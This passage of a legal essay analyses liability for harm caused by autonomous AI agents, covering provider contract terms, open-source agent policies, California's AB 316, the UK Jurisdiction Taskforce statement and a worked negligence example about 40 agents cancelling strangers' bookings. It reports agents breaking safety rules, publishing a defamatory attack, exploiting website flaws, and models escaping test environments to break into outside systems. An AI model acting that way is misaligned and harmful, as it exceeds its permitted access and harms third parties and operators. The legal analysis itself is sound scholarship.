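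Section 14 probably doesn't cover most API customers. OpenAI's service terms do bind them, but the first section, which covers the API, has no duty of oversight like section 14's. It requires customers to follow the API's documentation and sets rules for synthetic voices, such as getting a person's consent before copying their voice. Section 14 applies to "dots and related agentic features", a phrase that OpenAI does not define. OpenAI's multi-agent mode for the API could plausibly count as a related feature. A model that answers requests from somebody's OpenClaw installation is less likely to count, because OpenAI did not build the agent. OpenAI therefore states a duty to supervise for a product that runs on its own computers, while a hobbyist with a home-made swarm gets only the general rule that customers are responsible for their accounts.

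### Usage rules and the power to cut a customer off

All three providers also ban certain uses. Google's general API terms prohibit customers from using an API to "defame, abuse, harass, stalk, or threaten others", and from allowing anyone acting on their behalf to do so. OpenAI prohibits uses that violate the rights of third parties. Anthropic makes its usage policy part of the contract and requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and what they are doing. These bans cover much of what went wrong in 2026. If a Gemini model had written the attack on Shambaugh, Google would have had good grounds to suspend the operator, even one who had never read the post.

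Google would not have been obliged to suspend access, because each contract provides only that the provider "may" do so. A gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list could complain to Anthropic, but could not use Anthropic's contract with the operator to demand that the agent stop. None of the providers promises its customers that it will watch for harm to outsiders. Google reserves the right to monitor API use, and for paid Gemini services it keeps prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations of its policy. The terms do not establish how often such checks would catch a harmful agent.

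The contracts remove one reason for a provider to hesitate before suspending a customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes the customer, and Google can end access "at any time without liability". OpenAI promises to keep some suspensions narrow and to give notice where it reasonably can, but it can act first in an emergency. A provider that wrongly cuts off a harmless swarm might lose a customer and some goodwill, but it would be unlikely to owe much in damages.

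Providers may also know who the operator is when the victim does not. Google forbids API customers from masking their identity, and OpenAI requires accurate account information. After OpenAI suspends or terminates a customer, it may share information about abusive content where that is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page also lists a procedure for civil subpoenas, which someone with a lawsuit can use to seek a user's data. A subpoena would help a person in Shambaugh's position only if they could work out which provider to ask, and MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between several. Even then, the request might fail if the operator had used a false name and a prepaid card.

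### Licences, code hosts and open-source projects

The framework developer promises even less than the model provider. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a short, standard open-source licence. It lets people use, change and redistribute the software, but provides it "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the developers' liability for claims or damages. A volunteer who contributes to a free program could hardly accept more liability. But the same terms cover default settings that thousands of people never change, including the one that lets new skills take effect without approval.

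Licences also differ on self-modification. OpenClaw's licence permits an agent's operator to alter the framework, so an agent that rewrites its own code doesn't breach the licence. OpenAI forbids customers to modify software it supplies for installation on their own machines, unless an open-source licence for that component grants the right. An agent that patched such a component to get past an error could put its operator in breach without the operator knowing about the change.

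GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to create each account. They permit a "machine account" for automated work if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does. Under these terms, a human is responsible for every agent on GitHub, but that person can meet the contact requirement with a working email address, and other users cannot see who it is. The account "crabby-rathbun" had an operator throughout the affair, but Shambaugh had no way to hold that person to a promise made to GitHub.

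Open-source projects have begun to write stricter rules, though unevenly. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, June 2026) compares the policies of six organisations: the mathematics library SymPy, the compiler project LLVM, matplotlib, and the OpenInfra, Apache and Linux Foundations. It distinguishes a person who uses AI as a writing aid from an agent that submits work without a human approving each step. Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly address such agents. The other four assign responsibility to "the contributor", which works badly when no person takes responsibility for the contribution.

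The same agent tested two of these policies by submitting code to matplotlib on 9 February and to SymPy on 11 February. Matplotlib had a rule against autonomous agents, and Shambaugh applied it. SymPy's policy was written for people using AI tools, and after the incident someone wrote on the project's mailing list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable." Manita then proposed an amendment, which SymPy closed without adopting. The related issue was still open on 7 May. Manita, one of the paper's authors, therefore has a personal stake in its criticism of SymPy, but anyone can check the central point against the policies.

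| Organisation | Approach to AI contributions | Addresses agents acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | A human must review the work and be able to answer questions about it | Yes, prohibits them |
| matplotlib | Contributors must understand and explain their changes; offenders face a ban and a report to GitHub | Yes, prohibits them |
| OpenInfra | Mandatory labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted work, with human review | No |
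| SymPy | Contributors must understand the code they submit | No |
| Apache | Mainly copyright and licensing, with recommended labels | No |
| Linux Foundation | Copyright and licensing | No |

Manita and Amari also scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects. LLVM came first with 20 points out of 30, matplotlib and OpenInfra followed with 18 each, and the Linux Foundation came last with 7. The individual scores are more informative than the totals. The Linux Foundation gets 4 of its 7 points for licensing, the problem its policy was written to address, and it leaves much else to individual projects. Matplotlib gets full marks for enforcement.

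Even matplotlib has limited power to enforce its rules. The project can reject code, ban an account and report it to GitHub, which can remove the account. Matplotlib could not take down the post on the agent's blog, though GitHub, which hosted the blog, could have. Many of these rules exist to save reviewers from spending time on large numbers of weak contributions. LLVM gave that as its reason, and the data-transfer project curl ended its paid programme for reporting security flaws in February 2026 after too many poor AI-written reports. Such rules can keep an agent out of a project, but they do not compensate anyone the agent harms after its rejection.

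### Why a stranger is outside the contract

A contract binds people because they agreed to it, so a model provider and an operator cannot use one to take away somebody else's rights. The booking service never accepted Anthropic's cap or OpenAI's disclaimer, so neither ordinarily limits what the service can claim. It still needs a claim that the general law recognises, such as negligence.

The booking service also cannot ordinarily enforce promises that the operator made to the provider. Some contracts deliberately give rights to outsiders, but Google states that its API terms create no "third party beneficiary rights". If a customer breaches those terms by leaving a Gemini agent unsupervised, Google can act on the breach, but anyone the agent harms cannot.

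The victim might still be able to use the clause as evidence that the operator was careless, by showing that the operator accepted a written duty to supervise, set limits or review outputs, and ignored it. A court would not have to treat the provider's wording as the legal standard of care. The provider could also cite the clause in its own defence, arguing that it reasonably relied on the customer to supervise. That argument is weaker if the provider knew that such customers rarely did.

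If an agent opens an account on a website and accepts its terms, the site may be able to argue that the operator is now its customer. Andrew presumably had some agreement with his gym. The booking service in the invented case has no agreement with the company or the model provider, so it has to rely on the general law against both.

### The booking case in dollars

The company in that case spends $1,500 a month on its model API, or $18,000 a year. Its 40 agents have cost the booking service $400,000, and the company has $30,000 in the bank.

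Suppose first that the booking service sues the company and wins, and the company tries to recover the loss from its model provider. The ordinary cap would limit recovery from Anthropic or OpenAI to the $18,000 the company paid in the previous twelve months. Google's cap would be six months' payments, or $9,000. A company that had started its swarm two months earlier would have paid only $3,000, and could recover no more than that from any of them. To recover anything, the company would need a valid claim against a provider that sold the service largely "as is". It would also have to get past the exclusions for indirect losses and, in Google's case, for "financial losses". The providers' indemnities would not help, because they cover intellectual property claims and this claim is about a cancelled booking.

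If the company used OpenAI's multi-agent mode, it might get nothing, because the mode is still in beta and under the May 2025 agreement OpenAI accepts no liability in connection with beta services. At best, the company would get the full $18,000 and, together with its own money, could pay the booking service $48,000, or 12% of the loss.

Now suppose the booking service sues the model provider directly, and a court finds the provider liable for the full $400,000. Tort law determines whether a court should do so, and the cap doesn't affect the answer. The provider pays, then seeks to recover the money from its customer under the indemnity.

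OpenAI would have the easiest argument for indemnity. Its terms cover third parties' claims "related to" customer applications, even if the customer broke no rule, and a swarm built on the API looks very much like a customer application. Google would have to show that the claim arose from the customer's misuse, its breach of the terms, or content and data it sent to the API. Google's indemnity binds only businesses, so a private hobbyist would not owe it.

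Anthropic would have to tie the claim to the company's inputs or to a breach of Anthropic's usage rules. Inputs and outputs are hard to separate when an agent modifies itself. The model writes a new instruction as an output, and the framework saves it in the shared file, then sends the file back to the model as an input with the next request. The company may never have seen the instruction that led to the cancellations. Anthropic could still argue that the instruction was the company's input because it came through an account the company is responsible for.

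If the court held Anthropic liable for its own carelessness, the company could invoke an exclusion in Anthropic's terms. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own "violations of law" or breach of the agreement. Lawyers could dispute whether ordinary negligence is a violation of law in that sense. Public rulings on such clauses may be slow to appear because Anthropic and OpenAI both send contract disputes to private arbitration.

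If the indemnity does hold, its amount has no limit, because Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt indemnities from the cap. The exemption applies to both sides, but the provider's indemnity covers only intellectual property, so in a case like this one the exemption works against the customer. The company can claim at most $18,000 from the provider, while the provider can claim $400,000 from the company, plus the cost of defending the lawsuit. The provider would collect no more than $30,000, leaving it with at least $370,000 of the loss. It would collect less if the booking service or the company's own lawyers had already been paid from the company's bank account.

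A small startup accepts OpenAI's standard Services Agreement by clicking, but a larger customer can get different terms. The version for US government agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, contains no indemnity from the customer, and its liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. Bargaining power only partly explains these differences, because federal law generally prevents agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses. The government version marks the indemnity section as "reserved", which suggests that the standard agreement still contained an indemnity.

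The indemnity is riskier for an individual than for the company in this example. A hobbyist who accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms in their own name could owe the money personally, without the protection of a limited company. The provider would be more likely to recover from a careful person with savings than from someone who had none or had given a false name. None of the clauses compared here requires a customer to carry insurance, or to show that it could pay, before it starts 40 agents.

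## The view that the operator should answer under existing law

Many lawyers and officials think the general law, which the booking service in the invented case has to rely on, is good enough. They say the service should sue the company that ran the agents, because the company chose to run 40 of them, set their goal, gave them their access and stood to profit from their work.

### A tool and the person who uses it

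Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. He said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads this as a criticism of companies that describe their agents as independent actors to escape liability. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had blamed a system for slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

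That isn't true of every incident. The agent at PocketOS broke its written safety rules, so Brinsa, who uses the same example, puts more weight on access than on orders. The agent stayed within the access its token gave it, and "access usually decides how much damage is possible". This is the better argument for the incidents of 2026, in which agents mostly improvised, because somebody connected the agent to the tools that made the harm possible, even if the operator didn't order it.

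The argument from benefit came up when California debated its law on AI defences. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quotes a supporting group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, as saying that those who "reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks and responsibilities". This argument fits a startup better than a hobbyist whose agent submits free code to a charting library, although the hobbyist also benefits by getting some enjoyment from the experiment.

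None of these arguments immediately separates the operator from the model provider, which also profits. Ferguson's remarks followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the same company had trained and run the models. His 2024 dissent, written when he was a commissioner, is more helpful. It opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with many uses is not liable just because a customer could deceive people with it. In Brinsa's summary, the provider becomes liable when it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool to break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was its chairman. Taken together, his two positions make the operator answer first, and the model provider only if it had reason to know that the operator would break the law.

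Brinsa points out that Ferguson's opinion is not law, and the FTC could do little for the booking service. The agency enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but private victims cannot sue under it. Its current inquiry into agents concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). A stranger with a $400,000 loss would have to sue under other law.

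### What California's AB 316 removes and what it keeps

California enacted part of this view in Assembly Bill 316, which became Civil Code section 1714.46 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that cancels bookings on a website easily meets this definition.

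Under subsection (b) of AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to both the model provider, who developed the AI, and the operator, who used it. An operator who lets agents rewrite their own instructions has arguably modified the AI too. The subsection does not determine which of them is liable.

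Subsection (c) lists what a defendant can still argue. Paragraph (1) allows any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", so the company in the booking case could try to show that the bookings would have vanished anyway, or that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Paragraph (2) allows evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity", so the company could point out that the booking service never checked who was cancelling. It could also argue that the model provider was careless, but this would not reduce what it owes the booking service for a financial loss, because California generally lets a victim collect all of such a loss from any one of several careless defendants. The company would have to recover the provider's share from it afterwards.

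The version that legislators debated in spring 2025 had no subsection (c). The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, wrote to the Senate committee that they understood the bill's purpose but feared a court might read it broadly and exclude any evidence about the AI, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Subsection (c) of the final text protects evidence on the same three subjects.

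The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Because of the addition, the enacted law expressly allows that argument. A defendant's lawyer may not tell the jury that the agent acted by itself, but can usually tell them that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to do what it did.

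AB 316 probably matters most where a defendant wants to treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer. If a criminal stabs someone, the criminal's free choice normally breaks the legal connection between the knife's maker and the wound. Subsection (b) prevents an operator from arguing that an agent's "choice" has the same effect. Courts will have to distinguish that argument from the evidence about causation that the law still permits. The law is otherwise modest, and even the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy called the bill a "small step". The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned defence, and it noted that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims.

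### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The committee's only example of someone trying this defence came from Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot said to buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

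Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt*, but the ruling binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. It came from an online tribunal that handles small claims, generally up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Other courts do not have to follow it, and neither do the tribunal's own members in later cases. A judge in California or London could still adopt the reasoning because it is sensible, and most judges probably would on the narrow point that a chatbot is not a separate defendant.

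Moffatt also had an easier case than the booking service would. He was a paying customer who relied on an answer the chatbot gave on Air Canada's behalf, on the airline's own site. The booking service had no dealings with the company that ran the 40 agents, and the agents made no statements to it on anyone's behalf.

### The UK statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) makes the most detailed case that existing law is adequate. It is a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. On 7 July 2026 it published a legal statement on unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The statement is not binding. But English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, so this one may well influence the first cases.

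The UKJT defines AI as autonomous technology and starts from the fact that English law does not recognise an AI as a person. An AI therefore cannot owe anyone money, and courts must divide responsibility among the people and companies that develop, supply and use it. Contracts between those parties will usually determine who is responsible. Where there is no contract, the main question will be negligence. The UKJT sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

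An AI's lack of legal personality also rules out vicarious liability, the doctrine that looks most natural for agents, because the operator would have to answer for a legal wrong by the AI, and an AI cannot commit one. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly.

Under existing law, a business may therefore reduce its liability for the same mistake by replacing staff with agents, which is awkward for the view that existing law is enough. Suppose the company had hired a student to manage its bookings, and the student had wrongfully cancelled 3,000 strangers' reservations as part of the job. The company would probably have to pay, however carefully it had trained and supervised the student. If an agent does the same thing, the booking service must prove that the company itself was careless.

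Non-delegable duties narrow this difference in a few relationships. These are duties that a person cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes an example from the UKJT in which a National Health Service trust uses another company's diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. These duties are of little use to the booking service, because an operator does not normally owe one to a stranger on the internet.

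So most claims will depend on an ordinary duty of care, which the UKJT expects to vary along the supply chain. The maker of a narrow product, such as a tool that reads medical scans, may owe a duty if it should have known that the tool would make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because customers can use the model in so many ways. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), liability is more likely to fall on careless users and on developers of narrow applications. The company in the booking case fits both descriptions, since it built a booking system from a general-purpose model and then used it.

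The panel also thinks that a developer who issues updates to fix known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman found this surprising because it seems to penalise developers for being helpful. But the firm adds that a developer who withholds a safety update could face a claim for that instead. This could matter for OpenClaw, whose maintainers regularly change defaults on other people's machines.

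Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT as calling it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. If a criminal misuses an AI, by contrast, its developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse when they should have. The UKJT compares them to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

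Two smaller parts of the statement, on record-keeping and defamation, bear on agents that hobbyists leave running. If a defendant's failure to keep records made the cause of a loss harder to establish, a court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour, so an operator gains less than one might expect from deleting an agent's logs. In defamation, a person counts as a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The UKJT considers this more likely if they reviewed the text first or deployed the AI to publish statements in the course of business. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to blog but denied reading the attack on Shambaugh, and was apparently not running a business, so they could argue that neither example applies. But a standing order to blog looks a lot like authorisation. It would also be strange if not reading an agent's posts protected its operator, and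 Freshfields includes publication without adequate oversight among the facts that make liability more likely.

When nobody was careless, English law can give a clear answer, but it is usually that the victim gets nothing. The UKJT expects strict product liability to apply mainly when AI is part of a physical product. In other cases without fault, it says, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". That is its description of the current law. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms, is now reviewing that law as it applies to software.

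### The booking case in negligence

American lawyers often explain carelessness with a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under that test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. English courts weigh the same considerations, usually without calculating.

Suppose someone at the company could approve every request to change another business's records before the framework sends it. This would take about 40 hours a year and cost $2,000. It would reduce the annual chance of the agents causing a $400,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%.

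- Expected yearly loss without the step: 1% × $400,000 = $4,000
- Expected yearly loss with the step: 0.1% × $400,000 = $400
- Expected loss prevented: $3,600

The company saved $2,000 by exposing other people to an extra $3,600 of expected loss, so by this test it was careless. The whole loss counts, including the part the company could never pay.

The answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the yearly chance of the loss were 0.5% without the step and 0.05% with it, the step would prevent $1,800 of expected loss, and the company could reasonably have skipped it. The step breaks even when the yearly chance without it is about 0.56%, or one such loss in 180 years of running a company like this. No incident count is nearly good enough to distinguish 0.5% from 1%.

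The booking service can avoid much of this problem by choosing a cheaper precaution. The 3,000 cancellations cost $400,000, or about $133 each. If a $100 software change had stopped the agents after ten cancellations and alerted a person, the loss would have been about $1,330. Leaving out that limit would have been careless even if the yearly chance of the full loss was as low as 0.03%. A company unfamiliar with the Hand test should still be able to see that its agents have no good reason to cancel 3,000 bookings.

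The booking service must also prove that the missing precaution caused its loss. If the approval step cuts the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.1%, it would have prevented nine out of ten of these losses, well above the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court requires.

Causation is harder to prove when the precaution is less reliable. A $1,000 check might cut the chance of a loss only from 1% to 0.6%. Omitting it is careless because it prevents $1,600 of expected loss, but it would have stopped only four losses in ten. The booking service would therefore recover nothing under the ordinary rule. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where courts sometimes compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. The booking service would then get 40% of its loss, or $160,000. This would extend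 the law, since courts that accept the idea have mostly kept it to medical cases.

Finally, the company would blame the missing check in the booking service's software. Both California and English law let a court reduce damages for the claimant's own carelessness. If a court put 30% of the blame on the booking service, the award would fall to $280,000.

### When the harm was not foreseeable

Now suppose the agents only read public web pages to compare prices. An unknown fault in the booking service's software deletes a booking whenever a program opens that booking's page. The agents open 3,000 pages, and the service again loses $400,000.

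The company would almost certainly win. A reasonable person does not expect that looking at a price will cancel a stranger's booking, and someone approving changes to records would have seen none to approve. AB 316 would not help the booking service, because the company would be arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, not that the agent acted autonomously. English law would leave the booking service to bear the loss, which seems fair because its own software was at fault.

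The original facts are harder, because the company can say that nobody had reported this particular flaw. But negligence usually requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp that workmen had left by an open manhole fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim although nobody could have predicted the explosion, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. Likewise, it is enough that the company could have foreseen that agents with access to booking sites might change bookings they have no right to change. The company would struggle to deny that it could have foreseen this after the gym incident in Melbourne made international news.

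A harm becomes more foreseeable as failures of its kind are publicized. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly says that claimants can increasingly describe bias, invented facts and overreliance on AI as known risks. Operators will find it harder in 2027 than in 2025 to argue that a harm was unforeseeable, but the first victims of a new kind of failure will still have the weakest claims.

A careful operator can also cause foreseeable harm. With the approval step in place, the company in the first example still has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $400,000 loss. Among 1,000 equally careful companies, we would expect about one such loss a year, and the victim would have no claim in negligence against the company that caused it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents. People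 who are content with existing law have to accept these uncompensated losses so that careful people can use agents. The law in many places treats careful drivers the same way, although drivers usually have to carry insurance.

### Hobbyists who cannot judge the risk

Critics say this view puts responsibility on the person who understands the system least. Herbosch, who thinks existing law can handle agents with some adjustments, concedes much of this. He argues that the developer is usually best placed to prevent harm, and that a user's responsibility should grow with their "capacity to make informed deployment decisions". A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate should answer for relying on it, while the owner of a self-driving car, who cannot assess the software, should answer for much less.

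Negligence law is stricter than Herbosch. Courts generally judge defendants by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever their experience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, because the people she might hit needed the same protection. By analogy, a beginner who gives an agent the power to act on strangers' accounts could not use inexperience as a defence.

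Hobbyists can also see some of the danger without technical knowledge. MJ Rathbun's operator did not have to understand how a language model works to realise that an agent with a public blog and orders not to ask questions might publish something harmful. Australia's cyber-security agency has told individuals in plain language to use agents for low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions. People who cannot judge the risk can at least give the agent less access.

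This reply is convincing for passwords, spending limits and approval, which the operator has to think about during setup. It is much weaker for settings the operator never sees, such as OpenClaw's default for new skills. A court could still find a beginner careless for running software they had not read about, but the framework developer made the more important choice by setting the default.

### Purely financial loss

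The claim in the booking case may fail even though the company was careless, because nobody was injured and nothing physical was damaged. Courts are wary of claims for purely financial loss because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles sued a gas company after a months-long leak drove thousands of residents, including their customers, out of the area. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the businesses had lost only income. English law has a similar general rule, with exceptions such as when the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant.

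This is a serious problem for the view that ordinary negligence already covers agents. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who offers a qualified defence of negligence for developers of general-purpose models, describes tort law as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury. But a hobbyist's agents work through accounts and messages, so they are much more likely to cost somebody money than to injure them. The UKJT's draft applied negligence to both physical and economic harm, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, but negligence law's restrictions on claims for financial loss would still apply.

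The booking service has a better argument than the businesses near the gas leak. Those businesses lost money indirectly, because their customers had moved away, and many others lost money the same way. The agents acted directly on the booking service's own records, and a ruling in its favour would not lead to claims from a whole town. The service could also argue that destroying its records was damage to property, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. I expect some judges would accept one of these arguments, but the service could not count on it.

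Defamation is an exception, because a person in Shambaugh's position can sue over damage to their reputation without having suffered physical injury or property damage, provided they can find the operator.

### Crimes that require intent

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but it is harder to say whether an operator is liable when an agent does it. Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and an operator who asked an agent to book a gym class may have had no such intention. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

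Incidents at companies much larger than a two-person startup have raised the same question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could face liability under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls the question untested.

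The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on what a person intended, which makes it hard to apply when an agent does the hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees with Ferguson that agents do not act independently of the people who make them. But he told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that neither civil nor criminal hacking law is well equipped to extend liability to agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Requiring intent is right for criminal punishment, since few people would want to imprison a hobbyist because an agent found a flaw in a gym's website. However, the Act also lets victims sue for some financial losses, including the cost of restoring data and income lost while a service was down. Negligence law, which covers carelessness, often excludes such losses.

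So the booking service could lose under the hacking statute because the company did not intend the access, and in negligence because the damage was only financial. It would have a stronger case if the company knew what the agent was doing. The Act requires intentional access, but some of its provisions do not require intent to cause damage. If the two founders saw the first 50 cancellations in a log and left the agent running, the booking service could argue that they intended the unauthorised access behind the other 2,950.

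## The view that model providers should owe duties for what customers build

Even if the booking service wins its full claim, it can collect no more than the $30,000 in the company's bank account. Some lawyers, campaigners and politicians would let it claim the other $370,000 from the model provider. They argue that the provider, besides being able to pay, helped to cause the loss and could have prevented it more cheaply than anyone else.

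### What the provider contributes

The company's two founders gave their agents a goal but presumably did not tell them what to do if a website let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. How the agents responded when they found such a website depended largely on the model's training, in which the provider rewards some ways of finishing a task and penalises others. The provider therefore shaped how the agents tended to act before the company had thought of a use for them.

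The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have "exclusive control" over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Developers do have that control over the model, but not over the agent a customer builds with it. For example, the line about not standing down in MJ Rathbun's personality file came from the operator or the agent, not a provider. A differently trained model might have ignored that line, so the training and the file probably both helped cause the attack on Shambaugh.

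Providers also know more than operators about how their models fail, because they can compare complaints from thousands of customers and run their own tests, while an operator sees only its own agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during testing, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. None of them could now plausibly deny knowing that a capable agent may use a security flaw as a shortcut. However, these tests can overstate the danger of the models that customers rent, because OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for at least one test.

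A provider can also fix a problem for all its customers at once. If training a model to stop and ask before it uses such a flaw cost $2 million, and 100,000 customers used the model, the fix would cost $20 per customer. The company in the booking case could not make the same change because it cannot edit a rented model's weights.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. His approach compares everyone who could have taken a precaution, whereas a court applying the Hand test considers whether one defendant skipped a precaution that was worth its price.

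In the booking case, the company's $2,000 approval step would prevent $3,600 of expected loss a year. Suppose the provider has a safeguard that cuts the risk by the same amount, from 1% to 0.1%, for $200 a year per customer.

- Net gain from the company's approval step: $3,600 − $2,000 = $1,600
- Net gain from the provider's safeguard: $3,600 − $200 = $3,400

Doing both would be wasteful, because the safeguard leaves only $400 of expected loss. If the approval step prevented 90% of that, the company would be spending $2,000 to avoid $360 in expected losses. On these figures, the duty belongs with the provider.

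The company can lose only the $30,000 it has, so cutting its risk by 0.9 percentage points saves it $270 a year. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for the approval step, however clearly the law requires it. It would just about be willing to pay the provider $200 for the cheaper safeguard, but a company with less than about $22,000 would not. A provider that had to cover the full $400,000 would readily install the safeguard.

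The result depends on the assumption that every customer who pays for the safeguard poses the same risk. Most API customers may never run an agent that can access a stranger's records. If only one customer in ten does, the safeguard costs $2,000 for each risky customer, the same as the approval step. If fewer than one in 18 do, the safeguard costs more than the losses it prevents. The provider could reduce the cost by applying the safeguard only to accounts that seem to run unattended agents, but it would need a way to recognise them.

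Calabresi's method doesn't always place responsibility on the provider, either. MJ Rathbun's operator would have needed about five minutes to read the 1,100-word post before it was published. At PocketOS, a narrower access token or a separate backup would have prevented most of the damage, and only PocketOS and its cloud host could have arranged those. The provider is most likely to be the least-cost avoider when the harm comes from a model behavior that appears in many customers' agents.

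### Five different duties

People who say that providers should be responsible may have very different obligations in mind. In the booking case, they would work as follows.

| Duty | What it would ask of the provider | What the booking service would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Train and test the model so that it does not exploit security flaws to finish a task | A reasonable provider would have built the model differently |
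| Warning | Tell customers that the model sometimes does this | The provider knew or should have known, and a warning would have changed what the company did |
| Monitoring | Look for signs of harm in customers' traffic | A reasonable provider would have noticed the cancellations |
| Cutting off access | Suspend a customer after learning of the harm | The provider knew and did not act in time |
| Strict liability | Pay for the damage, whatever precautions it took | The model caused the loss |

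Safe design protects strangers even when the operator is careless or anonymous, but a model often can't tell whether an action is authorised. A request to cancel 3,000 bookings looks the same whether it comes from the hotel that owns them or from somebody else's agent. The provider can still train the model to ask when it notices, as the Melbourne agent did, that a site does not check permissions.

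A warning is easy to give, but the booking service would never receive it, and a hobbyist may never read it. It also affects liability in a way that campaigners may not want. After a clear warning, the company can no longer argue that the cancellations were unforeseeable, which strengthens the claim against it, but the company has $30,000. The claim against the provider, which could pay, becomes weaker because the provider can argue that it left the decision to an informed customer.

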